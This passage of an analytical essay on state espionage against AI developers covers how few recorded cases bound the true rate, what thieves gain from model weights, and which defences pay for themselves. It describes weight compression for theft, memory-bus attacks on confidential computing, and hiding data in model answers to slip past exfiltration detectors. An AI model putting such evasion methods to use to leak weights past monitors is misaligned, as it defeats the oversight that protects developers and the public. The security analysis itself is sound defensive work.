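All this explains how these operations could be common yet missing from the record, but it doesn't show that they are common. They may be missing mainly because they are rare, and good evidence supports that too. Remote hacking is cheaper and puts fewer officers at risk. The NSA's count of its remote operations and Aid's figure for CIA break-ins suggest that physical entry was rare by comparison. Both figures came from inside the intelligence services, so they don't depend on victims detecting the operations.

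Frequent operations should also produce frequent accidents. Travelling teams can get caught, employees can report a recruiter, and a repair technician might find an implant by chance. Recruitment does lead to a small but steady number of court cases. But apart from reported sightings of US location trackers, nobody outside government seems to have publicly shown an altered AI server. This is evidence that such tampering is rare, but it is weaker than it looks because inspections can miss implants. An American technician inspected the typewriters at the US embassy in Moscow in 1978 and missed the bugs inside them.

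More breach reports of the same kind will not resolve the question, since both explanations predict few cases. The most useful evidence would come from the attackers. An agency's internal tally of the shipments it altered in one year would be more informative than another decade of data from victims. The leaked NSA documents do not give a total.

Captured equipment is the next best evidence, because it can hold traces of operations that succeeded. The GRU team's devices pointed to earlier trips to Rio, Lausanne and Kuala Lumpur. The thefts of anti-doping data had made headlines, but the public apparently hadn't known that any of the three trips was a close-access operation. If public records captured most such trips, at least one of these would probably have been known already. Three trips by the same two officers are a tiny sample, but they are some evidence that the records miss most of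 what travelling teams do.

A data centre operator could test whether hardware interdiction is rare by inspecting new servers without waiting for a suspicion. It could secretly alter a few servers, then have its inspectors take apart a random selection that includes them. If the inspectors found all the planted changes and nothing else, interdiction would start to look rare, at least for that operator. The American search in Moscow in 1984 came close to this, although it began with a tip about a different country's embassy.

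Investigators can detect many cases of a state operation once they know what to look for, as with North Korea's IT workers. Verizon reports that Amazon alone stopped more than 1,800 of their attempts to infiltrate it by spotting a delay in their keystrokes. These workers are unusually easy to count, but the case shows that a large state operation can run inside many companies before it appears in any statistics.

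This evidence suggests that both explanations are partly right. Intelligence services almost certainly hack remotely far more often than they intercept equipment, travel to a target or enter a building, but victims' data miss most of the operations that use these other methods. The balance between the two explanations differs by method. Courts have documented enough recruited employees to show that several states repeatedly use them against companies. The best evidence of interdiction is still a few American documents from more than a decade ago and the Soviet typewriters, which is too little to estimate how often any state intercepts equipment today.

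## What can be inferred from few or no recorded cases

Even an empty record can rule some things out. How much it rules out depends on three quantities: the true number of operations per company per year (λ, lambda), the number of firm-years the data cover (N), and the probability that an operation is recorded (r). Ten companies over ten years make 100 firm-years. Nobody has measured λ or r for AI developers, so the values in these calculations are invented. They show how the answer depends on the assumptions and do not estimate the size of the danger.

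### Counting with most cases missing

The expected number of recorded cases is λ × N × r, where λ is the recruitment rate per firm-year, N is the number of firm-years, and r is the share of cases that enter the dataset. Suppose intelligence services recruit employees at a rate of 5% per firm-year. Over 100 firm-years, they would make five recruitments on average. If every case enters the dataset (r = 1), it will contain about five. If only one case in 20 does (r = 0.05), the average is 0.25, and the dataset will usually contain none.

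The actual number varies by chance. Statisticians often model this variation with the Poisson distribution, which suits events that happen independently at a steady average rate. If each event also has the same independent chance of being recorded, the recorded events follow a Poisson distribution too, with the smaller mean λNr. Stoner, Economou and Drummond (2018), in *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data*, used a version of this thinned Poisson model to estimate how many tuberculosis cases Brazil's health system had missed.

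Under this model, the chance of an empty record is e^(−λNr). Suppose one security chief thinks recruitment is common (λ = 5%) and another thinks it is rare (λ = 0.2%). If every case is recorded (r = 1), the chance of an empty record after 100 firm-years is 0.7% if the first chief is right and 82% if the second is, so an empty record is strong evidence for the second view. If only 5% of cases are recorded (r = 0.05), the chances are 78% and 99%, so an empty record hardly favours either view.

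Collecting more data of the same kind won't separate λ, the rate of operations, from r, the share that gets recorded. A rate of 10% with r = 0.05 and a rate of 0.5% with r = 1 predict the same counts. Brennan, Bannick and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data*, point out that perfect reporting always fits the counts unless the analyst adds another assumption. Anyone who treats breach statistics as a direct measure of how often operations occur is therefore assuming r = 1.

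*A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses* (Bradshaw and Blei, 2024) addresses this problem for American colleges, where 42% of yearly reports listed no assaults. A college might report none because it is safe or because students don't come forward. The paper uses a national survey that asks people about crimes whether or not they told the police. Nobody can survey companies about spying in quite the same way, because a company may not know it happened.

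### The rule of three

An empty record can still limit how high the rate could be. The usual limit is the 95% upper bound, the rate at which the chance of an empty record is only 5%. Setting e^(−λNr) equal to 0.05 and taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives λNr = 2.996, so the bound on λ is about 3/(N × r).

Doctors know the version with r = 1 as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have not yet had a particular disaster. After 100 operations without one, the true risk could still be as high as 3%, assuming the surgeon would have noticed any that occurred. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long.

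For 100 firm-years, the bound depends heavily on r. One recorded case raises the bound by a little more than half, because the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7.

| Recording probability (r) | N × r | Upper bound on yearly rate, no recorded cases | Upper bound on yearly rate, one recorded case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 3% | 4.7% |
| 0.5 | 50 | 6% | 9.5% |
| 0.2 | 20 | 15% | 24% |
| 0.05 | 5 | 60% | 95% |

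The product N × r works like a number of fully observed firm-years. With r = 0.05, 100 firm-years are equivalent to five fully observed ones. The bound of 60% means 0.6 operations per firm-year, or about a 45% chance that a given company suffers at least one operation in a year.

Quoting the 60% as the risk would be a mistake, because the same empty record is also compatible with a rate of 0.1% or zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows how a cautious upper bound can backfire in later calculations. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme that had correctly cleared about 13,000 others. Using the rule of three as a "conservative" figure for false alarms gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disease, while the paper's best estimate gave 5.3%. Similarly, a company that budgeted for hardware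 tampering as if the rate were 60% could take money from defences against phishing.

### Adding a prior estimate

Setting a budget requires a best estimate of the rate as well as a bound on it. Bayesian statistics produces an estimate by combining the record with a prior, which describes what someone believed about the rate before seeing the data. For Poisson counts, a convenient prior is the gamma distribution, which has two parameters, shape and rate, and a mean equal to the shape divided by the rate. A prior with shape 1 and rate 50 has a mean of 2% and expresses 95% confidence that the true figure is below about 6%.

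Updating the prior means adding the number of recorded cases to its shape and N × r to its rate. *Probabilistic Frequency Hazard Analysis* (2026) uses this method, with r = 1, for parts of the British electricity system with no failures in a four-year record. Estimating their failure rate as zero would have removed them from the risk calculation.

If every case is recorded (r = 1), 100 firm-years with no recorded cases lower the estimate from 2% to 1/(50 + 100), or 0.67%. If 5% of cases are recorded (r = 0.05), the estimate falls only to 1/(50 + 5), or 1.8%. A single recorded case would double either result, to 1.3% or 3.6%. When r is low, a first confirmed case should therefore change people's estimates far more than another decade without one.

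People with different priors will also go on disagreeing. In the next table, all three priors have shape 1.

| Estimate before the data | After no cases, r = 1 | After no cases, r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.17% | 0.20% |
| 2% | 0.67% | 1.8% |
| 10% | 0.91% | 6.7% |

The highest starting estimate is 50 times the lowest. Good data shrink that ratio to about five, but poor data leave it at 34. If r is near 0.05, the dispute over AI security is mostly about starting estimates, and both sides would do better to argue about them directly.

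Choosing a "neutral" prior does not avoid the problem. Winkler and colleagues tried several standard ones on a drug that had caused no serious reactions in 167 patients, and got upper bounds on the reaction rate from almost zero to 1.8%. The problem is worse for under-reported counts. Bradshaw and Blei cite earlier work in which vague priors on both the true rate and the reporting rate produced an infinite estimate of the true rate.

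### Where a prior could come from

Winkler and colleagues suggest starting from the known rate of something similar, then stating how far the true rate could plausibly be from it. The drug in their example was a new dye for X-ray images. An older dye caused serious reactions in 15 of every 10,000 patients, so they used 0.15% as the prior mean and assumed a 95% chance that the new dye's risk was below 0.75%. After none of the 167 patients had a reaction, their estimate fell to 0.022%.

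The estimate fell surprisingly far, to about a seventh of its starting value, even though a dye exactly as risky as the old one would have caused no reactions in 167 patients 78% of the time. It fell so far because of the prior's shape, which put most of the probability very close to zero. *Improved control of Dirichlet location and scale near the boundary* (2024) describes the same problem. In its example, the prior's mean equalled the true probability of one in 1,000, but the resulting intervals contained the true value only about 10% of the time.

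The company example is just as sensitive to the choice of prior. A gamma prior with shape 0.1 and rate 5 also has a mean of 2%, but it suits someone who thinks states probably never use a method and, if they do, use it a lot. With no recorded cases, that person's estimate falls to 1% if r = 0.05 and to 0.1% if r = 1. Anyone who offers a prior should therefore say how likely they think very low rates are, as well as the average.

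For state operations, the closest thing to a known rate comes from estimating how many operations the attackers carry out. Suppose five intelligence services each carry out ten close-access operations a year against companies, and 2,500 companies are worth targeting. That makes 50 operations a year, or a rate of 2% per company per year. If a leading AI developer is five times as attractive a target as the average company on the list, its rate is 10%. These inputs are invented too, though ten operations a year is of the same order as Aid's unconfirmed figure for CIA break-ins. This method lets people dispute each input separately. For example, an official who knows how many teams a foreign service has could correct the number of operations without revealing any particular case.

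The same reasoning also limits how high the rate could plausibly be. A rate of 60% across 20 leading AI developers would mean 12 operations a year, which several large intelligence services could manage between them. Across 10,000 ordinary companies, it would mean 6,000 a year, which is hard to believe because each operation needs trained people on site.

### Ordinary companies and hardened ones

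Even a complete record of attacks on ordinary companies would be a poor guide for a company with strong defences against remote attack. The GRU reportedly sends officers to the target's location when remote hacking falls short. If other services do the same, they would need to travel more often for well-defended companies, where remote attacks fail more often.

Suppose that remote attacks fail in 5% of state campaigns against ordinary companies, and that the attackers send a team in person after 20% of those failures. They would then use close access in 0.05 × 0.20, or 1%, of campaigns. Against a hardened company, remote attacks might fail in 80% of campaigns. With the same 20% escalation rate, attackers would use close access in 0.80 × 0.20, or 16%, of campaigns.

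Close-access attacks differ even more in their share of successful campaigns. If half of close-access attempts work, they account for about 0.5% of successes against ordinary companies and 29% against hardened ones. The hardened company is still much safer overall, because attackers succeed in 28% of campaigns against it, compared with 95.5% against an ordinary company. Under-recording would widen the gap between published and true shares. If close-access cases were a tenth as likely as others to enter the statistics, they would make up about 0.1% of recorded campaigns against ordinary companies, compared with 16% of all actual campaigns against the hardened company.

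All this assumes that the escalation rate stays at 20%, which it may not. A company that defends its network well may also have good guards, and attackers who expect to be caught may give up or turn to a weaker competitor. If the escalation rate at hardened companies were only 5%, close access would feature in 4% of campaigns against them. But companies usually harden their networks because they own something valuable, and a state is more likely to persist against a valuable target. With an escalation rate of 40%, the share would be 32%. If a service expected a remote attempt to fail, it might also start by approaching an employee instead.

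The direction of the change is more certain than its size. The share would be higher at the hardened company than at the ordinary one unless the escalation rate fell from 20% to 1.25% or less. Deterrence could be that strong, but anyone who assumes so should explain why.

### How a quiet record can mislead

Polio in Nigeria shows that an absence of recorded cases can mislead even experts who allow for imperfect detection. From August 2014 to June 2016, the country's surveillance found no wild polio. A study of data up to March 2015 had concluded that, if the virus was still present, there was a more than 99% chance that a case would be detected by the end of that year. None was, but the virus was still present, and it reappeared in the north-eastern state of Borno in July 2016.

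Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination*, later estimated that surveillance had only a 5% to 9% chance per month of detecting infection at a low level. At the midpoint of 7%, the chance of missing it for 23 months in a row is 0.93^23, or about 19%. Someone who started out 50% confident that polio was gone should then have been about 84% confident, close to the full model's 85%. That leaves a 16% chance of being wrong, which is high when a mistake could mean withdrawing a vaccine too early.

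The virus had survived in an area where conflict made it hard for health workers to reach people, so detection was probably worst where it was most needed. Spies, unlike a virus, can choose the methods that their victims are least able to detect. Suppose an operation by a careless team has a 10% chance of being recorded and one by a careful team has none. If the two kinds of operation are equally common, the average r is 5%, but no number of years without a recorded case can put an upper bound on how often careful teams operate. *The Optimal Number of Surveys when Detectability Varies* notes that ecologists' methods for handling imperfect detection also tend to ignore random variation in how easy a species is to find.

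The Poisson model also assumes that events are independent, and state operations often aren't. A service that decides to target AI may approach ten companies in the same year, then none for several years. If operations always came in groups of ten, 100 firm-years would contain about as much information as ten independent ones, and the bound with r = 1 would rise from 3% to about 30%. Discoveries come in groups too, as when the equipment seized in The Hague exposed three earlier trips.

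Older firm-years may be even less informative, because few states had reason to steal an AI company's model weights before those models became valuable. If only 20 of the 100 firm-years come after that point, the bound with r = 1 is 15%.

In his USENIX column *The Denominator* (2015), the security researcher Dan Geer argues that a day without a major internet attack does not make one less likely. His example is from September 2001, when a fast-spreading virus called Nimda was leaving backdoors in computers across the internet. Somebody could have used those backdoors to spread an older, still available virus that made modems repeatedly dial the US emergency number. That could have jammed emergency lines nationwide, and Geer thinks only luck prevented it.

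Geer is right that a lucky escape is poor evidence of safety, but his general claim is too strong. If the rate of attacks is steady and people would notice at least some of them, each year with no recorded attacks should lower the estimated rate a little. His argument is strongest where the rate is changing quickly, as it plausibly is for the theft of AI models.

A count can also be too high. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* explains that disease programmes usually assume no false positives, because investigators follow up each positive result until they confirm it or rule it out. Allegations of hardware tampering have no such procedure, and the Super Micro dispute was still unresolved years later. When r is 0.05, one recorded case doubles the estimate, so a single false report could double it in error.

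### Keeping the recording probability honest

Assuming a low enough r makes any rate consistent with a lack of recorded cases. Someone who insists that the rate is 60% can explain 100 firm-years without a recorded case by setting r at 0.05, and 1,000 by lowering it to 0.005. Herley similarly complains that supporters of a defence can explain away any result. Fixing r, or a range for it, before looking at the next batch of data prevents this. Someone who commits to 0.05 has to accept that 1,000 firm-years without a recorded case would lower the upper bound on the rate to 6%.

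An empty record is weak evidence that r is low, since poor recording makes empty records more likely. Suppose an analyst with the 2% prior thinks r is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.02. After 100 firm-years without a recorded case, the analyst should put the probability that r is 0.02 at about 66%, and the estimate of λ falls only from 2% to 1.6%. To estimate r better, the analyst needs cases that someone learned about by means other than the record.

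Declassified files would be the best source, because researchers could count how many of the listed operations were already in a dataset. The GRU equipment is a very small list of this kind, exposing three apparently unrecorded trips. Even if the trips were independent, three misses are compatible with an r as high as 63%. If a file listed 60 operations and none were in the dataset, the rule of three would put r below about 5%.

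Prosecutions provide a larger list of cases. If two of 20 prosecuted cases were already in a breach dataset, that would suggest a recording rate, r, of about 10%. The rate for all operations would probably be lower, because prosecutors only see cases that somebody has detected.

Researchers can also measure how often a search succeeds by planting the thing they are looking for. Yackel Adams, Lardner and colleagues (2018), in *Inferring the absence of an incipient population during a rapid response*, needed to decide when to stop looking for brown treesnakes, an invasive species, on the Pacific island of Rota. In earlier tests in an enclosure on Guam with 117 marked snakes, a standard night's search found any given snake about 7% of the time. The team halved this rate for Rota, assuming that well-fed snakes there would move around less. At the halved rate, searching 639 kilometres on Rota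 had a 99% chance of finding at least one snake if there was one per 4 hectares, but only a 17% chance if there was one per 100 hectares. The team found none, so it could rule out a dense population but not a sparse one.

The same reasoning applies when a company tests its inspectors by hiding 40 implants in servers. If the inspectors found all 40, they could still be missing up to about 7% of similar implants. A state's implant might be much harder to find than one the company made for a test, so the company should lower the measured detection rate, as the snake researchers did.

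In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Kison and colleagues (2023) had one team make changes to computer chips and another try to find them. According to Electronics For You, the searchers found every change in the three older generations of chip, with features of 90, 65 and 40 nanometres. They also wrongly flagged about 500 of the more than 1.5 million circuit elements they examined. Changes were harder to find in the 28-nanometre chip, and today's AI chips have much finer features.

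Hired or official testers can play the attacker against networks and buildings. In 2023 a team from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency tested a civilian federal agency, an exercise it later made public (CISA, 2024). SecurityWeek reports that five months after the test began, the tested agency's security staff still had not identified the intrusion. Sensors may also record an attack without anyone reacting. In simulations by the security company Picus, monitoring systems logged 58% of attacks but raised an alert for only 14%, according to eSecurity Planet's *Picus Blue Report Reveals Persistent Detection Gaps*.

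Tests of physical security give mixed results. In 2024, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) tried 27 times to carry prohibited items such as batons into federal buildings, and GAO reports that guards detected the items 14 times. GAO's *Facility Security* (2026) reports that staff at 30 medical facilities for veterans detected none of the prohibited weapons that investigators brought in. Government Executive (2026) reports that investigators got into non-public areas at eight of the 16 facilities where they tried. Hospitals are a poor model for a data centre because they admit visitors all day, and GAO did not choose the 30 facilities to be representative. But the tests show that detection can vary widely between places with security staff.

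Such tests measure only whether anyone notices, which is the first step towards a recorded case. If guards noticed half of all intruders and one in ten of those cases reached a dataset, r would be 5%. Analysts who multiply the probabilities of such steps should use their best estimate for each, because pessimistic estimates compound, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns. With three steps, a best estimate of 50% for each gives an r of 12.5%, while a pessimistic 20% gives 0.8%. Companies can measure the first step with their own tests, and Verizon could help measure the later ones by checking how many prosecuted cases appear in its files.

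## Which defences are worth buying for model weights

An AI developer has to set its security budget before anyone has measured how often states use these methods, but it can still work out what a state would gain from the weights. An intelligence service that can get most of that benefit more easily has little reason to intercept a server or spend years recruiting an engineer.

### What a state would gain from the theft

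A stolen copy loses value as better models appear. Suppose its value halves every six months. A state that gets the file out in a week keeps nearly all the value, while one that takes a year ends up with a quarter.

Slow preparation hinders an attacker less than slow copying does. A source who takes two years to reach a trusted position can copy whatever model is newest by then, and perhaps the next one too. The same is true of an altered router that stays in service. Rapid progress in AI therefore favours operations that give lasting access over those that target a particular file.

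The thief also needs chips to run the model. Asking a stolen model for help with a weapon takes very few, but automating AI research would take enough to run many copies at once. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) mainly had automated research in mind when they drafted *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a standard for RAND's top security level. A state with few advanced chips would get less out of a stolen model, but it would also struggle to train its own, so a shortage could make theft either less or more attractive.

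File size protects the weights less than it seems to. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) shrank a small model to about a sixteenth of its size. After a little further training, its accuracy on a standard knowledge test was only 1.6% lower. A thief can compress a model more heavily than a company serving customers can, because the company needs to run it immediately, while the thief can work on restoring it first. The study also suggests that larger models might shrink by 100 times or more, but that projection is based on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, not on how well a restored model performed. Companies also often run their models at half or a quarter of full size already, so further compression would reduce the file by less.

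In the study's simple model of a theft over the network, defenders have a fixed chance p of noticing it each day, so a theft that takes T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. With p = 1%, a theft that takes 160 days succeeds 20% of the time, and one that takes 10 days succeeds 90% of the time. Compressing the weights shortens the transfer, which makes remote theft more attractive relative to sending somebody to carry out a drive.

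A state may not need to steal weights. It can download open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, or train its own model on a private model's answers. In September 2026, US agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale, possibly with their government's knowledge, according to IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms* (2026). Training on a model's answers puts no intelligence officer at risk of arrest. But Brown and colleagues note that the copies usually perform much worse than the originals, and the method works only on a model that outsiders can query.

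Slow and risky operations are therefore most attractive when a developer keeps its best model for internal use, that model is well ahead of open models, and remote theft is hard. Thiergart and colleagues expect the value of leading models to come increasingly from developers' own automated research rather than sales to customers. If they are right, copying a model through its outputs will become a poorer substitute for stealing its weights.

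### The break-even rule

Suppose a security measure costs C a year and cuts the chance of a loss L by a fraction f. If the yearly probability of the loss is p without the measure, the measure saves f × p × L a year on average. It pays for itself when p is greater than C/(f × L).

With C = $5 million, f = 0.5 and L = $1 billion, the threshold is 5/(0.5 × 1,000), or 1%. A developer that is confident the probability is above 1% doesn't need to know whether it is 3% or 10%, because the measure is worth buying in either case.

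It is easy to overstate f. Inspecting servers might halve the risk from altered hardware, but if altered hardware accounts for only a tenth of the total risk, inspections reduce the total by 5%. With f = 0.05, the total risk would have to exceed 10% a year for inspections to be worth buying. Attackers may also switch to another method, which would lower f further.

The threshold is lower for a measure that also protects against ordinary attacks. If the same $5 million measure saves $3 million a year by preventing ordinary breaches, protection against weight theft has to justify only the remaining $2 million, and the threshold falls to 0.4%.

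Lost staff time can cost more than equipment. If 500 researchers cost $1 million a year each and a rule wastes 2% of their time, the rule adds $10 million to C and raises the threshold from 1% to 3%. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted argued most about measures like this. They mostly agreed that strong security was needed and expensive, but disagreed about whether the benefit was worth the cost in a given company.

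The size of L is disputed, partly because much of the harm may fall on people outside the company. The company still has its own copy of the weights and may keep most of its customers. The next table uses invented loss figures and keeps C at $5 million and f at 0.5.

| Losses counted | L | Yearly probability above which the measure pays |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own | $200 million | 5% |
| The company's and moderate harm to the public | $1 billion | 1% |
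| The company's and severe harm to the public | $20 billion | 0.05% |

Suppose the true probability is 2% and the total loss would be $1 billion. The measure saves the company an average of $2 million a year, so a company that counts only its own losses will not spend $5 million on it, even though it saves $10 million a year when everyone's losses are counted. RAND warned that when a company's responsibility extends beyond its own finances, one security team's idiosyncratic view can affect far more than the company.

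There are also reasons to choose a lower L. If a state would have built an equally good model within a year anyway, the theft only brings the harm forward. If an open-weight model can already do the same dangerous things, the theft adds little. Disagreements about these points can easily change L by a factor of ten, which affects the decision as much as a tenfold disagreement about how often states attack.

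### What each measure would hinder

The next table gives rough judgements, because there is little public testing of most of these measures against a capable state.

| Measure | Interdiction | Close access | Human sources | Common attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on outbound data | Implants that use the network | Network intrusion, but not stolen drives | Copying over the network | Yes |
| Two-person access | Slightly | Use of one stolen login | Yes, unless two people collude | Yes |
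| Confidential computing | Some implants | Some tampering | Administrators who control a server | Yes |
| Tamper evidence and hardware checks | Yes | Devices added later | Devices an employee adds | Counterfeit parts |
| No wireless in secure areas | Implants that use existing Wi-Fi | Wi-Fi intrusion | Phones and some recorders | Stolen Wi-Fi passwords |
| Radio shielding | Implants that transmit by radio | Listening from nearby | Slightly | No |
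| Vetting | No | Contractors who let people in | Some | False identities |
| Travel and contact reporting | No | Attacks on travelling staff | Approaches from strangers | Some fraud |

### Outbound limits and two-person access

In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. It expects the limits will eventually be low enough that a thief would have great difficulty copying the weights out before somebody noticed. To set the limits, the company had to work out how data was leaving its systems, and it says this work also improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. That improvement would be useful even to a developer that doubts states will ever target it.

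Thiergart and colleagues propose a stricter version, in which hardware caps the flow of data even if every other defence fails. Their network has no outside connections, so it suits a model kept for the developer's own research better than one sold to customers. Staff would have to carry large amounts of data between sites on encrypted drives, which might rule out training one model across several sites. The draft does not yet specify how low the caps should be.

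A thief who compressed a terabyte of weights to a sixteenth of its size could send it out at a million bits a second in less than six days, instead of three months. A developer should therefore base its limit on the size of the smallest copy a thief could use, rather than the size of its own file.

A company that sells access to its model also has to let answers out. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) found that having a model rewrite its answers concisely, then compressing them, reduced them to about 3% of their original size. In a more extreme experiment, a small model generated ten yes-or-no questions about a problem and a larger model answered them, so only ten bits had to leave. On the easier tests, the small model then solved 23% to 72% of the problems that it had previously got wrong but a larger model could solve. On most of the tests, though,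 it did nearly as well when it answered its own questions, so much of the improvement came from the extra reasoning. Customers who pay for the larger model would notice if its answers were limited to ten bits per problem.

Developers can also check whether a model's answers contain hidden data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes such a check and recommends combining it with outbound limits and strong identity checks. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) tested a version on four models. It quickly caught the cruder attempts, but within 250 answers it missed some that hid only a few hundredths of a bit in each token. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking a terabyte would take about 270 trillion tokens, but leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take fewer than 10,000. These checks can therefore slow the theft of a large weight file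 but still fail to protect a key that decrypts another copy of the weights.

Limits on outbound network traffic do not stop someone from walking out with a drive. Two-person access, under which nobody can copy the weights alone, partly addresses this risk. Anthropic uses it for access to weights, and Thiergart and colleagues would also require two authorised people to be present in the most secure rooms.

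Nevo's illustration of 50 employees, each with a 2% chance of leaking the weights, shows roughly how much a two-person rule could help. The chance that at least one employee would leak them is 64%, but the chance that at least two would is 26%. If every theft needed two willing people, the risk would fall by about 60%, and by more if those two could not arrange to work together. However, the calculation assumes that employees decide independently, and at Twitter, Abouammo introduced his Saudi contact to a colleague who then looked up the same account. Rotating the pairs makes such collusion harder.

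The main drawback is delay, especially when something breaks at night and the second person is asleep. This doesn't have to slow most research. RAND notes that most uses of a model don't require free access to the full weights, so staff can work through an interface that lets them run the model but not copy it.

### Confidential computing and physical attacks on it

Confidential computing uses hardware to keep data secret from whoever controls the rest of the server. The server has to prove it is running in the protected mode, a step called attestation, before anyone sends it data or keys. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that encrypts the links between processors and protects the weights throughout. Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin system encrypts every link among 72 AI chips and 36 ordinary processors, according to VentureBeat.

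*CloakLM* (2026) explains that current Nvidia chips protect the weights in their own memory by controlling which programs can read them, but store them there unencrypted. Encrypting that memory would slow down every calculation too much.

This is a good defence against a hacker or a recruited cloud administrator who has taken over a server's operating system, but a much weaker one against someone who can open the machine. In 2025, researchers published three attacks, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, that use a device fitted to a server's memory to get at secrets the hardware is supposed to protect. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the TEE.fail equipment cost less than $1,000. The researchers also used stolen keys to undermine Nvidia's protections, so that AI work could run outside the protected mode. The references in *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) show that papers on Battering RAM and TEE.fail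 appeared at a major security conference in 2026.

AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation, because physical attacks are outside what its product is meant to stop. Intel (2025) takes the same position. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), a fix would require changes to the processor's memory encryption hardware.

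*TEE Anchor* also points out that an attacker has to install the device, so machines in guarded data centres are safer. Guards help against a burglar or a corrupt technician, but an intelligence service that intercepts a shipment could install a device before the server reaches the data centre. An inspector who opened the machine would have a good chance of seeing a device like the published ones, but a state might build a smaller one. A developer that relies on confidential computing to protect against states therefore also needs hardware checks.

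### Hardware checks, wireless bans and shielding

Thiergart and colleagues recommend inspecting critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, using X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests. They also want AI chips that detect tampering and can erase their secrets in response. For links between sites, they suggest using two encryption devices in series, each from a different maker, so that a spy would have to compromise both.

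Random inspections work best against an intelligence service that alters many machines. Suppose it alters 20 of 10,000 new servers. If the operator opens 200 at random, it has about a 33% chance of picking at least one altered server. If inspectors recognise only half of the implants, the chance of finding one falls to about 18%. If the service alters a single server, the chance of picking it is only 2%.

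The operator can do better by choosing which servers will hold weights or keys only after they arrive, and then inspecting all of those. Assigning machines late costs little and makes it harder for an intelligence service to know which one to alter. The inspections take skilled labour and keep expensive machines out of use. They also catch counterfeit parts, but do nothing about phishing or unpatched software. Puschner and colleagues' tests on chips suggest that changes inside a modern processor will be much harder for inspectors to find than an added component.

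Banning wireless equipment from secure areas is cheaper. Thiergart and colleagues would remove the wireless parts from every device in these areas and ban cameras, microphones and video conferencing. This would inconvenience few people in a server room, but staff in a research office would have to give up their phones and join calls from somewhere else. The ban would have blocked the route that the GRU used to enter the network in Washington, although two-factor authentication on the Wi-Fi would probably have done so more cheaply. The ban also would not protect laptops that staff take outside the secure area, such as to a hotel.

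A recent case at OpenAI shows why the ban covers microphones too. Tucker (2026), in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*, reported that the company found a recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room on 30 September 2026. The room had no security camera when someone planted the recorder. OpenAI said it used its own AI models to work out who was responsible, and the FBI arrested an engineer the following week. OpenAI had no sign that the engineer improperly accessed the weights. Prosecutors have charged the engineer with trying to intercept conversations, and no court has yet decided the case.

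Radio shielding stops signals from leaving a room or a server rack. Thiergart and colleagues would require racks that hold the most sensitive weights to weaken signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power, though they list the exact figure as an open question. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, found that, outside classified sites, data centre standards rarely recommend enough control of emissions. Shielding would have hindered the bugged typewriters in Moscow. It has almost no effect on ordinary crime and is difficult to add to a finished building.

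Whether shielding is worth buying depends heavily on what else the developer has done. Suppose it costs $10 million a year and cuts the total risk of theft by 2%. With L = $1 billion, it pays only if the yearly probability of theft is above 50%. With L = $20 billion, the threshold is 2.5%. If the developer has already closed most of the easier routes, radio signals will account for more of the remaining risk and shielding will cut that risk by more than 2%, so it makes sense to close those routes first.

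### Vetting, travel rules and the cost of suspicion

Thiergart and colleagues sort jobs into five levels by how much access they give to the weights. Everyone would fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and the company would interview people at the top two levels and their references. It would repeat the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" and think developers may need government help.

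Such checks can expose North Korean workers, but they are much less likely to catch an employee whom a foreign service recruits later, since that person had nothing to hide when hired. Even a fairly good screen would flag many innocent people. Suppose two of a company's 1,000 employees are working for a foreign service, and the screen catches half of them but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It would flag one source and about 50 innocent employees. The company would have to investigate all of them discreetly, or it could ruin innocent people's careers.

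Concentrating on employees from particular countries may save a company effort, but it could miss many of the sources. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 employees come from a country that worries the security team, and that 0.5% of them are sources, compared with 0.1% of the others. On average, there would be one source among the 200 and 0.8 among the other 800. A company that watched only the 200 would miss 44% of its sources and treat about 199 innocent people as suspects. The fivefold difference is invented, and the known cases give no basis for estimating the real one.

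This harm to innocent employees matters even if it doesn't affect the company's finances. It can also cost the company money. If ten researchers leave because their colleagues no longer trust them, and replacing each one costs $1 million, the company loses twice the price of the $5 million measure. Singling people out by national origin may also be illegal.

Suspicion can also make recruitment harder to detect, because employees who expect to lose their jobs for admitting they were approached have a strong reason to keep quiet. David Zheng, the GE engineer whom Xu approached, later helped the FBI catch him. Recruits can also be US citizens, as Abouammo was. In the OpenAI case, the US attorney general called the alleged plot an attempt "by a Saudi national", but according to Tucker, the complaint did not explain what the engineer meant to do with the recordings. The engineer's nationality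 doesn't show that a state was involved.

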